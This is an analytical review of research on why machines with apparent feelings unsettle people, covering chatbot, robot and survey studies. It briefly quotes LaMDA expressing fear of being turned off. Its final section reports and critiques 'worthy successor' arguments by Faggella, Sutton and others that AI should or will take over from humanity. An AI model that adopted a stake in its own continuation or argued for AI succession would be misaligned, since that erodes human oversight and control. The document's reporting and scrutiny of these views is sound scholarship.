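Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, studied the other side of this adjustment in three experiments with 920 people. They proposed that when robots seem to have more agency, people treat agency as a less important part of humanity, downplaying what they share with robots to preserve their sense of distinctiveness.

Together, the two papers suggest that as machines acquire human abilities, people stop basing their identity on some of those abilities and value the ones machines lack more. This could help the distinctiveness account explain a finding that expectation mismatch has trouble explaining. In Gray and Wegner's survey, people found self-control about as foreign to computers as hunger, yet a computer with self-control disturbed almost nobody. If people have already stopped basing their identity on planning and calculation, and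 now base it on feeling, a machine that plans would threaten that identity little compared with one that feels.

Neither paper establishes this explanation, though it is attractive. Santoro and Monin's experiment varied what people had just read about AI, not how threatened they felt, and people may have changed their answers without feeling any threat. Someone who takes "essential to being human" to mean roughly "what sets humans apart" has good reason to put more weight on morality and relationships after learning that machines can use language. Similarly, a zoologist who defined humans as the tool-using animal would revise that definition after learning that some birds use tools, without feeling threatened.

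Xu and colleagues address threat more directly, as the link between the robot's agency and the change in people's ideas. But they wanted to explain the importance of agency in humanity, not the eeriness of a machine. A sense of threat might change how people define themselves without being what makes a machine creepy. If redefinition works, it could even make machines less creepy, because people who have found a new basis for their uniqueness no longer need to defend the old one.

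Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will get used to advances in AI or keep finding new ways to distinguish themselves from machines. If people redefined humanity again, perhaps around having a body or being born, a machine with feelings would no longer threaten their distinctiveness. The threat to distinctiveness and expectation mismatch are therefore both explanations that allow the unease to fade, so its fading would not help us decide between them.

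Closeness between humans and machines can also lower people's view of humans. In research that PsyPost reported in 2025, people who watched a robot dance saw more of a mind in it than people who watched a robot do parkour, and they were more supportive of dehumanising workplace practices, such as invasive tracking of employees. Dancing and parkour differ in many ways, so the robot's apparent mind may not be the reason. But if it is, the statement in Ferrari and colleagues' questionnaire that robots lessen the value of human existence describes a real possibility, and agreeing with it is not merely vanity.

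### Robots identical to people

Today's robots don't have full human minds, so they are a poor test of whether people would ever accept a machine as an equal. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to imagine robots that nobody could tell apart from humans by appearance or behaviour. In the paper, "speciesism", a term from debates about the treatment of animals, means giving beings different moral worth because of their species.

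In the first of six studies, 204 people saw a picture of either a present-day humanlike robot or a human being. Some of those who saw a human were told it was an advanced robot. People expected to feel less comfortable with this supposed robot than with the human, although the pictures were the same. They preferred it to the present-day robots, but the comparison wasn't fair, because the present-day robots were chosen for looking uncanny and the supposed robots were photographs of ordinary people. The preference is therefore weak evidence against the idea that the most humanlike machine is the most threatening.

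The next two studies traced the discomfort to people's belief that the robots lacked certain qualities because they had no biological origin. The studies focused on qualities that are hard to observe, such as consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. In preliminary interviews, most participants had preferred humans even after being assured that the robots would be indistinguishable from them in every way, and many eventually gave biology as their reason.

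De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny such robots capabilities "as it suits them" rather than judging them rationally. The studies of biological origin don't justify such a harsh conclusion. Whether a being made of silicon could be conscious is an open question, and someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue has a reason to doubt that a perfect imitation has it, whether or not they want to favour humans. They may simply not believe an assurance that the robot is identical in every way.

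The sixth study is better evidence of a motive. When the researchers described the robots as workers in hazardous environments, people were less willing to grant that the robots could comprehend being harmed, and felt less moral concern for them. A dangerous job has no bearing on what a robot is made of or how its mind works, but it gives people a reason to hope that the robot can't be harmed. The researchers compare this to earlier findings that people thought kangaroos less capable of suffering when they were labeled as food. But the study manipulated only the wish to use robots with a clear conscience, which is a different motive from the wish to keep humans special.

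The fourth study comes closest to separating discomfort from identity threat. When De Freitas and colleagues described perfectly humanlike robots as capable of consciousness, people became more comfortable with them, but concerns about human distinctiveness persisted. If those concerns were the main source of the discomfort, a conscious robot should have made people less comfortable, because it shares more with them than an unconscious one. The participants were judging robots as service staff, so their greater comfort does not show that they found the robots less eerie. But the finding fits expectation mismatch well, since people may expect a robot that looks and acts exactly like a person to have an inner life, and feel more at ease when told it does.

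## Chatbots that speak of their own feelings

In most of the studies so far, researchers told people about a machine's feelings, but chatbots now describe feelings themselves. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) quotes his transcripts, in which LaMDA claimed to feel "happy or sad at times" and expressed a fear of being turned off. Gray and Wegner suggested in 2012 that a chatbot conveying emotions might be unnerving, but few experiments have tested this in conversation.

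### A counselling session with Cure

In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 Korean students, about three-quarters of them women, tried an AI counsellor called Cure. It discussed academic stress, relationships and time management with each student. The researchers had written all of its messages in advance, and students replied by pressing buttons with ready-made answers. Cure's picture was a photograph of a woman for about half the students and a faceless robotic device for the rest. All the students knew that Cure was an AI.

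The researchers varied what Cure disclosed about itself. One version stated as fact that people often struggle with academic stress because of high expectations. Another said that students it had counselled had told it they "felt overwhelmed and frustrated". In the third, Cure claimed to have had such feelings itself: "I have also felt held back by high expectations."

Jang and colleagues call these versions no, low and high self-disclosure. The low version reports what students felt, so only the high version attributes feelings to the machine. The table gives the averages on scales from 1 to 7, adjusted for how much of a mind each student already saw in AI counsellors. Trust means confidence in Cure's ability as a counsellor, and social presence is the sense of being with someone.

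| Cure's picture | Self-disclosure | Intimacy | Trust | Social presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic device | None | 3.25 | 4.12 | 2.76 |
| | Low (students' feelings) | 4.21 | 4.37 | 3.45 |
| | High (its own feelings) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 2.50 |
| Woman | None | 2.90 | 3.19 | 2.14 |
| | Low (students' feelings) | 3.35 | 3.83 | 3.20 |
| | High (its own feelings) | 4.11 | 4.26 | 2.82 |

When the chatbot Cure looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it talked about other students' feelings. If it said it had those feelings itself, intimacy fell by 0.76 points, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations. When Cure had a woman's face, the same claim raised intimacy by 0.76 points.

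The opposite patterns are clearest for intimacy. Trust in the machine-like Cure was also lower at high disclosure than at low disclosure, but the difference was not reliable once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Social presence fit the pattern only partly because it was highest at low disclosure for both pictures, and the researchers treat that result as tentative.

The peak for the machine-like Cure also depends heavily on one group. After an attention check, 52 students remained in the group that saw the robotic device and low disclosure. The researchers excluded 21 of them because an unusual number of responses had arrived within a short time, from people whose earlier answers differed from everyone else's. The exclusion looks sensible, because random allocation should have put only about 36 students in each group. But the researchers had not preregistered their analysis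 or predicted the shape of the pattern, so the study needs repeating before anyone designs a counsellor based on it.

### What a fall in intimacy can show

Jang and colleagues didn't measure eeriness, and they list this as a limitation. To measure intimacy, they asked, for example, whether Cure felt like a close friend and whether it was supportive. A student could feel less close to a counsellor because it seemed insincere or self-absorbed, without finding it creepy. Someone could also feel close to a chatbot and still be uneasy about it.

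The closest measure of unease was a set of questions about whether Cure's statements were inappropriate, uncomfortable, clearly wrong or awkward. For the machine-like Cure, the average was 2.80 at both low and high disclosure. Because the questions were about Cure's statements, they could miss a vague unease about the machine itself. Still, if its claim to have feelings had disturbed students much, their answers would probably have shown some of that discomfort.

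The comparison between high disclosure and none most closely matches the vignette experiments, and for the machine-like Cure the two did not differ reliably in intimacy (3.45 and 3.25). When Cure talked about its own feelings, it lost the advantage it gained from talking about students' feelings, but it did no worse than a version that kept to the facts.

Jang and colleagues attribute the loss to mismatched expectations. A simpler possibility is that students didn't believe Cure's claim to have feelings. A faceless device that has never taken an exam may sound false when it says high expectations once held it back. Ratings of how natural, conscious and lifelike the machine-like Cure seemed fell from 4.24 with low disclosure to 3.26 with high disclosure. Ratings of social presence, which included a question about whether Cure seemed to have real emotions, also fell. In Gray and Wegner's experiments,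 by contrast, people were uneasy about machines in which they saw more feeling.

The mediation analysis fits this reading. The claim to have feelings made Cure seem less human, which accounted for a loss of 0.56 points of intimacy. The claim's remaining effect was a gain of 0.27 points, just short of statistical significance. These correlations suggest that the claim might have brought students a little closer to Cure if it hadn't made Cure seem more artificial.

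In a separate check, however, 41 adults who read all three versions attributed more experience to Cure the more it disclosed, with averages of 3.24, 3.78 and 4.34. But they could compare the versions and see which was meant to sound most emotional. Students in the main experiment met only one version, and they answered the questions about experience before the session, and about AI counsellors in general. The check therefore can't show that the students took Cure's claims seriously. The researchers suggest also asking people in future studies whether they feel deceived.

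If the fall in intimacy did reflect unease, though, the results would count against the distinctiveness account. On that account, a counsellor with a human face and human feelings should threaten people most, but students felt closer to it than to a machine-like one that claimed the same feelings. Expectation mismatch would explain the results better, since people expect feelings to go with a human face. The results also resemble players' preference for matching looks and minds in the virtual café.

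Giving a chatbot a human face may make users uncomfortable as well as closer to it. Jang and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt more uncomfortable with a chatbot when it had a humanlike avatar. They also cite a study in which a chatbot answered users' painful disclosures with deep disclosures of its own. The chatbot failed to create intimacy, and its humanlike emotion unsettled some users. This study is more direct evidence of unease in conversation than anything Cure produced, though the evidence comes from users' comments rather than a comparison of eeriness scores.

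Most chatbots have no picture, a case the Cure experiment left out. Kishnani (2025), in a master's thesis also called *The Uncanny Valley*, studied text alone. Sixty people chatted with a person, a bot prompted to converse like a human or a bot prompted to seem uncanny. They rated the last both least likeable and least humanlike. This doesn't show a valley, because likeability could simply rise with humanlikeness. To find one, Kishnani would have needed a more obviously mechanical bot that people liked better.

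### Eerie and attractive at once

Zhao, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Does the Uncanny Valley Effect Exist When Voice Assistants Have Minds*, varied whether a voice assistant appeared to have agency, whether it appeared to have experience and whether it looked human. Experience affected how eerie, attractive and human the assistant seemed, while agency had no overall effect on any of the three. Gray and Wegner reported the same contrast for an imaginary supercomputer.

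The more humanlike an assistant appeared, the eerier and more attractive people rated it. Attractiveness predicted pleasure and arousal, but eeriness had no direct effect on either emotion, so people could evidently enjoy an assistant even if they found it rather eerie.

The study had only 34 participants and eight combinations of features, so it gives stronger evidence that eeriness and attraction can rise together than that eeriness has no negative emotional effects. If each participant counts as one data point, a sample of 34 has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.46 or larger. Measuring pleasure and arousal also misses much of what eeriness might produce, such as wariness or a wish to end the conversation. Zhao and colleagues still advise caution about giving assistants humanlike emotional experiences, to limit eeriness.

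Chatbots that express unpleasant feelings don't necessarily drive people away either. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to write as if they were anxious or not, and in another experiment as if they were extroverted or introverted. People felt more affiliation with models that shared their traits, even though they knew the models were artificial. The fear in the description of the supercomputer was not matched to its readers' traits, whereas an anxious person may find an anxious chatbot familiar rather than alarming.

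### More of a mind after a short demonstration

If talking with chatbots makes people see more of a mind in them, it might also make people more uneasy. In *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) tested the first of these effects in four experiments with models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's answers, and others chatted with one. Even brief exposure raised ratings of agency and, in some cases, of experience, according to a summary by one of the researchers, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026).

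Reading selected examples sometimes had a larger effect than live conversation. Many people who chatted asked factual questions, as they would with a search engine, whereas the examples could show humour and creativity. So talking with a machine doesn't necessarily make it seem more capable of feeling than reading about it does.

The reported results cover agency and experience but not unease, so they don't show whether unease also rose. Even if Gray and Wegner's account is right, unease might not have risen, because a good demonstration could raise both how much feeling people see in a machine and how much they expect it to have.

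People who had used chatbots more before the experiments also saw more of a mind in them. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) describes a similar link in earlier research, in which most American participants attributed at least some conscious experience to language models. Adults may be learning from chatbots to expect feelings from machines, the opposite of what children seem to learn from ordinary gadgets. If so, expectation mismatch predicts that the unease will fade with use. But people who readily see minds in objects may also be keener to use chatbots, and the researchers controlled only the brief exposure in the experiments.

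People's beliefs about chatbots also depend on how others describe them. Chen, Kim and colleagues found in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* that people attributed more mental capacities to language models after seeing them presented as companions. Companies that sell companion chatbots may therefore lead people to expect a chatbot to have feelings even before they talk to it.

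Exposure could also threaten people's sense that humans are distinctive. In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs (2025) reports that after encountering language models, people considered agency and experience less uniquely human but rated both more highly in themselves. They may have been defending themselves against a loss of status, or a machine's imitation of thought may have drawn their attention to their own thinking.

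### What companion use shows

Many people now talk with chatbots about personal matters. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, respondents were more likely to rate their AI companionship medium in quality than high or low. Nearly half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

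It is tempting to conclude that the aversion has faded, but these figures are compatible with no change at all. When Grundke and colleagues described the robot Ellix as having a mind, Americans rated their unease at 3.78 out of 7 on average. Their reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 1.9. If the answers were spread roughly in a bell shape, the share of people scoring below 3 was

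P(unease < 3) ≈ Φ((3 − 3.78) / 1.9) ≈ 0.34

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point. So about a third of people may have felt little unease even in an experiment that found a clear aversion on average. Ellix isn't a chatbot, and these weren't the people Gallup surveyed, so the similarity to 33% is a coincidence. But a machine can make the average person more uneasy and still find millions of willing users.

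Those users are probably not typical. In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and those with online-only friends were more likely to seek companionship from AI. Jacobs found that loneliness predicted seeing more experience in language models, though not more agency, and that the link depended on how much people had used such models. Lonely people may therefore be drawn to the quality that unnerves others. But the Gallup researchers warn that their survey can't establish whether loneliness leads people to AI or AI use makes them lonelier.

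Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on whom researchers count. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as AI companion users, including anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves in the past six months. Only 31% of this group, or about 8% of adult internet users, considered their AI a friend. One person in the group wrote that the idea of AI "being anything personal is abhorrent to me".

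Another user called ChatGPT "Bestie" and considered it a friend, but had "some fears of what AI will do and be capable of". Such mixed feelings fit the voice assistant results and Dang and Liu's finding that people see robots with minds as both allies and enemies. But this user feared what AI might do, not that it might have feelings. The survey's list of bad feelings after a chat included confusion and insecurity but not eeriness, so we can't tell from it how many users felt attached and creeped out at the same time.

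A mix of liking and unease, together with self-selection, explains the evidence better than a general fading of the aversion. Both explanations have some direct support, but none of these studies tested for fading by measuring the same people's unease before and after they became regular users. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that followed more than 2,000 people for 12 months and found that chatbots did not relieve their loneliness. Researchers could track eeriness in the same way, ideally after choosing at random who starts using a companion.

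They would also need to ask what users believe about their companions. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. Some may find this easy because they think nobody is listening. In the Elon survey, one user praised AI for having no ego, and only 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. If people think their companion feels nothing, confiding in it doesn't show that they accept a machine with feelings. If they came to believe that a new version could really be hurt or lonely, their eeriness ratings would be a much better test of whether the aversion had gone.

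## Sentient AI compared with autonomous AI

Companion chatbots seem to have feelings, AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, and stories about AI often give one machine both capacities. Pauketat and colleagues separated the two in three pilot studies and four preregistered experiments on how Americans react to an AI that governs its own actions, has feelings, does both or does neither. They measured how much mind people saw in the AI, what treatment they thought AI deserved, how harmful they expected AI to be, and whether they wanted to ban advanced forms of it. They didn't measure eeriness, so their results can't directly confirm or overturn Gray and Wegner's.

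### An assistant called Corion

The pilot studies, with 374 people, explored what non-specialists mean by "autonomy" and "sentience". In their own definitions, 124 people connected autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. Self-awareness and humanlike intelligence were prominent under sentience, along with pain, pleasure and moods, and free will appeared under both words. Someone who hears only that an AI is sentient may therefore assume it also has a will of its own. The remaining 150 people tested drafts of the descriptions.

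In the main experiments, all participants read about Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and searches for information. The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time". When a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The Corion without autonomy stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The sentient Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities" and moods that ranged from mild irritation to intense excitement. It "felt intense pleasure" at the breeze and stayed content for a long time, while the Corion without sentience felt nothing.

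All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Unfair overtime matters more to an assistant that can be miserable, so this story may have strengthened the effect of sentience on moral concern.

Participants rated Corion's mind from 0 to 100. The other questions were about robots and AI in general, on scales from 1 to 7. Two sets of questions measured moral consideration, one about treatment, such as whether AIs deserve respect, and the other about whether fairness applies to them. Questions about perceived harm included whether AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people". Questions about bans covered AI sentience and AI-enhanced humans.

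### Four experiments

Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only Corion's autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256) varied only its sentience. Experiments 3 (741) and 4 (1,451) varied both traits, using four versions of Corion. Experiment 4 also dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the text.

The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, with "n.s." for effects that were not statistically significant. The values for the last two experiments are approximate, converted from the published F values with the same formula used for the virtual café game.

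| Outcome | Exp. 1: autonomy | Exp. 2: sentience | Exp. 3: autonomy | Exp. 3: sentience | Exp. 4: autonomy | Exp. 4: sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion's perceived mind | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.82 | 2.49 | 0.71 | 1.97 |
| Better treatment of AI | 0.44 | 0.24 (n.s.) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Fairness towards AI | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 (n.s.) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Perceived harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | n.s. | 0.11 | n.s. |
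| Support for bans | n.s. | 0.30 | n.s. | −0.15 | n.s. | n.s. |

The paper almost certainly misprints the number of people in Experiment 4 who failed the attention check in the group that read about neither capacity. It gives 114, but the totals add up only if the number was 14. In the other groups, 9 to 22 people failed, so a true count of 114 would have meant uneven losses that could spoil the random assignment.

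Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raises moral consideration more than autonomy does, while autonomy raises perceived threat more. The claim about moral consideration is weaker than it sounds. In the first two experiments, autonomy had the larger effect on how people thought AI deserved to be treated. Across the experiments, weighted by sample size, the average effect on treatment is 0.31 for sentience and 0.26 for autonomy, and the average effect on fairness is 0.25 for sentience and 0.18 for autonomy. The 95% margin of error on each difference is about ±0.11, so chance could easily explain both. The paper's meta-analysis found a larger effect for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70), but it pooled all the outcomes, including perceived mind, on which sentience had a much larger effect.

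The experiments give better evidence that sentience or autonomy alone makes people more concerned about AI. In Experiment 4, people were least concerned about the Corion with neither capacity, and only slightly more concerned about the one with both than about those with one.

Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, although the effect was tiny in the largest. Sentience increased it only in Experiment 2. The average effect was 0.16 for autonomy and at most 0.08 for sentience. In Experiment 4, no two versions of Corion differed reliably in perceived harm in pairwise comparisons. Autonomy therefore had the more consistent effect, but both effects were small, and they don't show that the public fears autonomous machines and is relaxed about sentient ones.

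Sentience made AI seem more harmful only in Experiment 2, where participants had to guess whether the sentient Corion was autonomous. Many evidently guessed that it was, since the description of its feelings raised ratings of its autonomy by 37 points out of 100 (d = 1.64). The later experiments described its autonomy separately. In those, the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell to about d = 0.45, and its effect on perceived harm disappeared. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people felt threatened by the sentient Corion because they assumed it was also autonomous, and an exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 gives this some support.

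They also point out that ChatGPT had appeared by Experiment 3 and changed the news about AI. Their other suggestion, that the explicit labels confused people, has less support, because removing the labels didn't restore the effect. Repeating Experiment 2 today would help choose between the remaining two explanations. If sentience alone still made AI seem more harmful, the changed news would not explain why the effect disappeared.

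Support for bans followed no clear pattern. The sentient Corion increased it in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3 and left it unchanged in Experiment 4. People who expected more harm from AI were consistently more supportive of bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, but reading a page about one imaginary assistant may not be enough to change people's views on global policy.

### Eerie, threatening or worth protecting

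Gray and Wegner found that people were much more unnerved by a computer that could feel than by one that could plan. In the experiments with Corion, autonomy raised perceived threat more reliably than sentience did. These findings are compatible because eeriness is a feeling about a machine, while perceived threat is a belief about what machines may do. Moral consideration is a separate judgement about what people owe machines.

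There is no reason why one capacity should determine whether a machine can hurt people, whether people can wrong it, and whether it makes them uneasy. A machine needs some ability to act before it can hurt anyone, so autonomy is directly relevant to harm, and feelings matter to harm mainly if the machine can act on them. Feelings are directly relevant to whether people can wrong the machine. We can't infer from either of these points what will make people uneasy.

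Another difference is that Gray and Wegner asked how people felt about the computer they had just read about, while Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI in general might do harm. Someone could find Corion alarming and still think most AI is safe, which would make the effects on threat look small.

The machines were also described differently. The Delta-Cray supercomputer could feel hunger and fear, while Corion enjoyed a breeze. The Delta-Cray's agency consisted of planning, self-control and independent action, but Corion abandoned its assigned work to follow its own interests. Pauketat and colleagues therefore gave Corion more pleasant feelings and a more worrying kind of independence, which would make sentience seem less threatening and autonomy more so.

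Eleven years of AI news may also have mattered. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found that US adults felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021 and saw more of a mind in it. A computer that acts independently was largely science fiction to the students who read about the Delta-Cray. People who have since heard about AI agents may take the dangers of such a computer more seriously.

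The contrast between threat and eeriness doesn't fit well with the idea that feeling machines are eerie because they threaten human distinctiveness. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which capacities that people consider uniquely human, such as autonomy, seem more under threat from nonhumans than pain or sensory perception, which people share with chimpanzees and chickens. If so, an independent computer should threaten human distinctiveness more than one that feels hunger, yet the computer that felt hunger was the one that unnerved people. Defenders of the distinctiveness account could reply that people judge what is special about humans differently when they compare themselves with machines. Feeling may seem ordinary when the comparison is with chickens, which feel pain, but special when it is with calculators, which don't. The reply is plausible, but the Corion experiments didn't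 test it.

A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would use six versions of Corion, combining autonomy or no autonomy with no feelings, pleasant feelings, or hunger and fear. Every version would state whether Corion was autonomous and what feelings it had, if any, so that readers didn't have to guess. Each participant would rate one version on how uneasy it made them, how likely it was to harm people and how wrong it would be to mistreat it, with the three sets of questions in random order. With 200 people per version, or 1,200 in all, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.2 from either kind of feeling. Further groups would read the original Delta-Cray descriptions word for word.

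If the two studies disagreed because they measured different outcomes, even pleasant feelings should make Corion eerier, while autonomy should make it seem more dangerous. If they disagreed because they described different kinds of feeling, only hunger and fear should increase unease. If people have changed since 2012, the original descriptions should produce a much smaller difference than they did then, although a new sample would differ from the old one in other ways too.

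The most informative version would be one in which Corion feels hunger and fear but can't act on them. If people thought it harmless and still found it eerie, fear of what a desperate machine might do could not fully explain the eeriness.

### Respect for sentient AI and support for a ban

The Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research organisation where Pauketat works, has used the AIMS survey since 2021 to ask samples of US adults, chosen to match the census, about the moral and social standing of AI. Respondents read a definition of sentience that gives "happiness and suffering" as examples, then say how far they agree with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives the results of three waves of the survey.

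| Year | Respondents | Support for a ban on AI sentience |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
| 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |

These percentages leave out people who chose "no opinion", so they overstate support among the public as a whole. Each four-point step could be noise, but the eight-point rise over three years is probably real.

Many of the people who wanted a ban also thought that sentient AI would deserve decent treatment. In the first wave, as Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis report in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022), 75% agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect", and 48% would include them in the moral circle, meaning the beings whose interests count morally. If nearly everyone answered both questions, simple arithmetic gives the smallest possible overlap between respect and support for a ban:

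75% + 58% − 100% = 33%

So at least about a third of respondents must have held both views, and the true share is probably higher.

The concern had limits, since only about a quarter agreed that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues, and most people thought that AIs should be subservient to humans. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing that something deserves respect, and the researchers accept that some may tend to agree with any statement in a survey. That tendency would also inflate support for the ban, which respondents express by agreeing.

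Support for the ban also depends on who is asked. In 2024 the researchers gave the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Of these, 57% supported the ban, nine percentage points fewer than in the main sample. They were also less concerned about AI's welfare and saw less risk in AI. All four Corion experiments recruited from Prolific, so the average levels of threat and concern they found may be lower than in the country as a whole, but this doesn't undermine their comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

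*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found much less support for a ban. The survey asked 825 US adults in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, defined as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. 31% agreed that governments should ban it, while 41% disagreed. Respondents were stricter about developers, with 41% agreeing that they should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreeing.

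Part of the gap between the surveys comes from their scales. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral midpoint, whereas the AIMS percentages include only people who took a side. Among Dreksler and colleagues' respondents who took a side, support for a government ban was 31 / (31 + 41), or about 43%. They also recruited from Prolific, so the fair comparison is with 57%, which leaves a gap of 14 points. The wording probably explains much of that gap. "Sentience" may sound more alarming than "subjective experience", and a definition that mentions suffering gives people a reason to want a ban.

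### Reasons to want a ban

That reason need not involve aversion to the machine. People who want to outlaw breeding dogs that can hardly breathe are usually fond of dogs. They object to creating an animal that will suffer, and someone could object to sentient AI on the same grounds. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Dreksler and colleagues cite, has argued for a global moratorium on creating artificial experience because it might cause suffering. A person who accepts this argument would answer "strongly agree" to the AIMS question without finding sentient machines creepy or dangerous.

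Respondents had some grounds for such a view. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025), they rated the extent to which people would exploit sentient AI's labour at 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the extent to which people would use it as a research subject at 3.43. But those who expected more exploitation or more cruelty were no more likely to support bans (both correlations were 0.00), whereas support for bans had a correlation of 0.47 with perceived harm from AI.

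In 2021, more people supported a ban on developing AI sentience than a ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent. People who opposed sentient AI mainly to protect the AIs should have disliked forced labour at least as much, so this result also suggests other motives, though some respondents may not have thought that "consent" applies to a machine.

So compassion is probably not the main motive, but it could still motivate many people. The correlations use average support for three bans, on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, and pity for a suffering AI is hardly relevant to the last two. Opposite motives could also cancel out in the correlations, if some people support a ban because they care about sentient AI and others because they want nothing to do with it.

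Fear of harm isn't the same as aversion either. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and it makes sense to oppose a technology one considers dangerous, even if it seems pleasant. Distrust of the people in charge is another motive. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of the 2023 AIMS data, people who trusted AI companies and AI itself less were more supportive of regulation. They might think differently about the same machine if more trustworthy people controlled it.

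Dreksler and colleagues say they can't tell whether support for governance comes from concern for humans, concern for AI or a more general caution. Pollsters could investigate this by asking four groups of respondents about a ban on sentient AI. One group would be told that the AI could never suffer, another that it could never harm anyone, a third would be told both, and a fourth neither. If support fell when suffering was ruled out, compassion would be part of the explanation, and if it fell when harm was ruled out, fear would be. Respondents who believed both guarantees and still wanted a ban would come closest to objecting to machine sentience itself.

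## What makes a machine successor acceptable, and what the aversion responds to

Most Americans in the AIMS survey would outlaw sentient AI, but a small group of technologists hopes that a conscious machine will take humanity's place. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster, calls such a machine a "worthy successor". Sutner and Ajao, who interviewed him for TechTarget, quote his definition of it as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". But a machine could outthink and outlive everyone without having any moral value, so Faggella needs a further argument to show that greater ability would bring greater moral value.

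### The worthy successor

He gave one at an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, which the journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Consciousness, which makes experience and moral value possible, may be rarer and more precious than anything else that exists.
2. Humans carry it at present, but they may not be its best carriers.
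3. AI could spread it much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine.
4. So humans should let AI take over.

Faggella's premises support replacing humans only if humans get in the way or use up something the machines need. Otherwise, an AI that can spread consciousness through the galaxy can do so while people go on living on Earth, and a universe with both would contain more of what he values. Part of his case is a forecast. He told Sutner and Ajao that once AI matches human intelligence in general, humanity will probably "fade out", and that people won't have much control over this but could try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

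According to Vox, the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not everyone there agreed with Faggella. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool, and others wanted to upgrade humans or merge them with machines. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel he could accept the end of humanity because the human spirit would live on in AI, which has learned from human text. That reason would apply equally to a machine that feels nothing.

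The cosmologist Martin Rees is more demanding, at least in the title of his interview with Faggella on The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Rees thinks the tragedy would be wasting the chance to start a far more diverse and powerful form of intelligence, rather than losing the human species. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the pro-AI movement known as effective accelerationism, appeals instead to the universe's supposed drive toward greater intelligence. He has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

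It is unclear how many people in the industry share these views. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo quotes an AI lab employee who sees no alternative to rule by a superintelligence but adds, "It's not my preferred outcome". Counting people who are merely resigned to this outcome as supporters would exaggerate the movement's size. But even a small movement could matter. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whose interview Qureshi summarises, points out that very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may affect everyone else.

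Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, thinks succession will happen whether or not anybody wants it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody can make decisions for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will take over.

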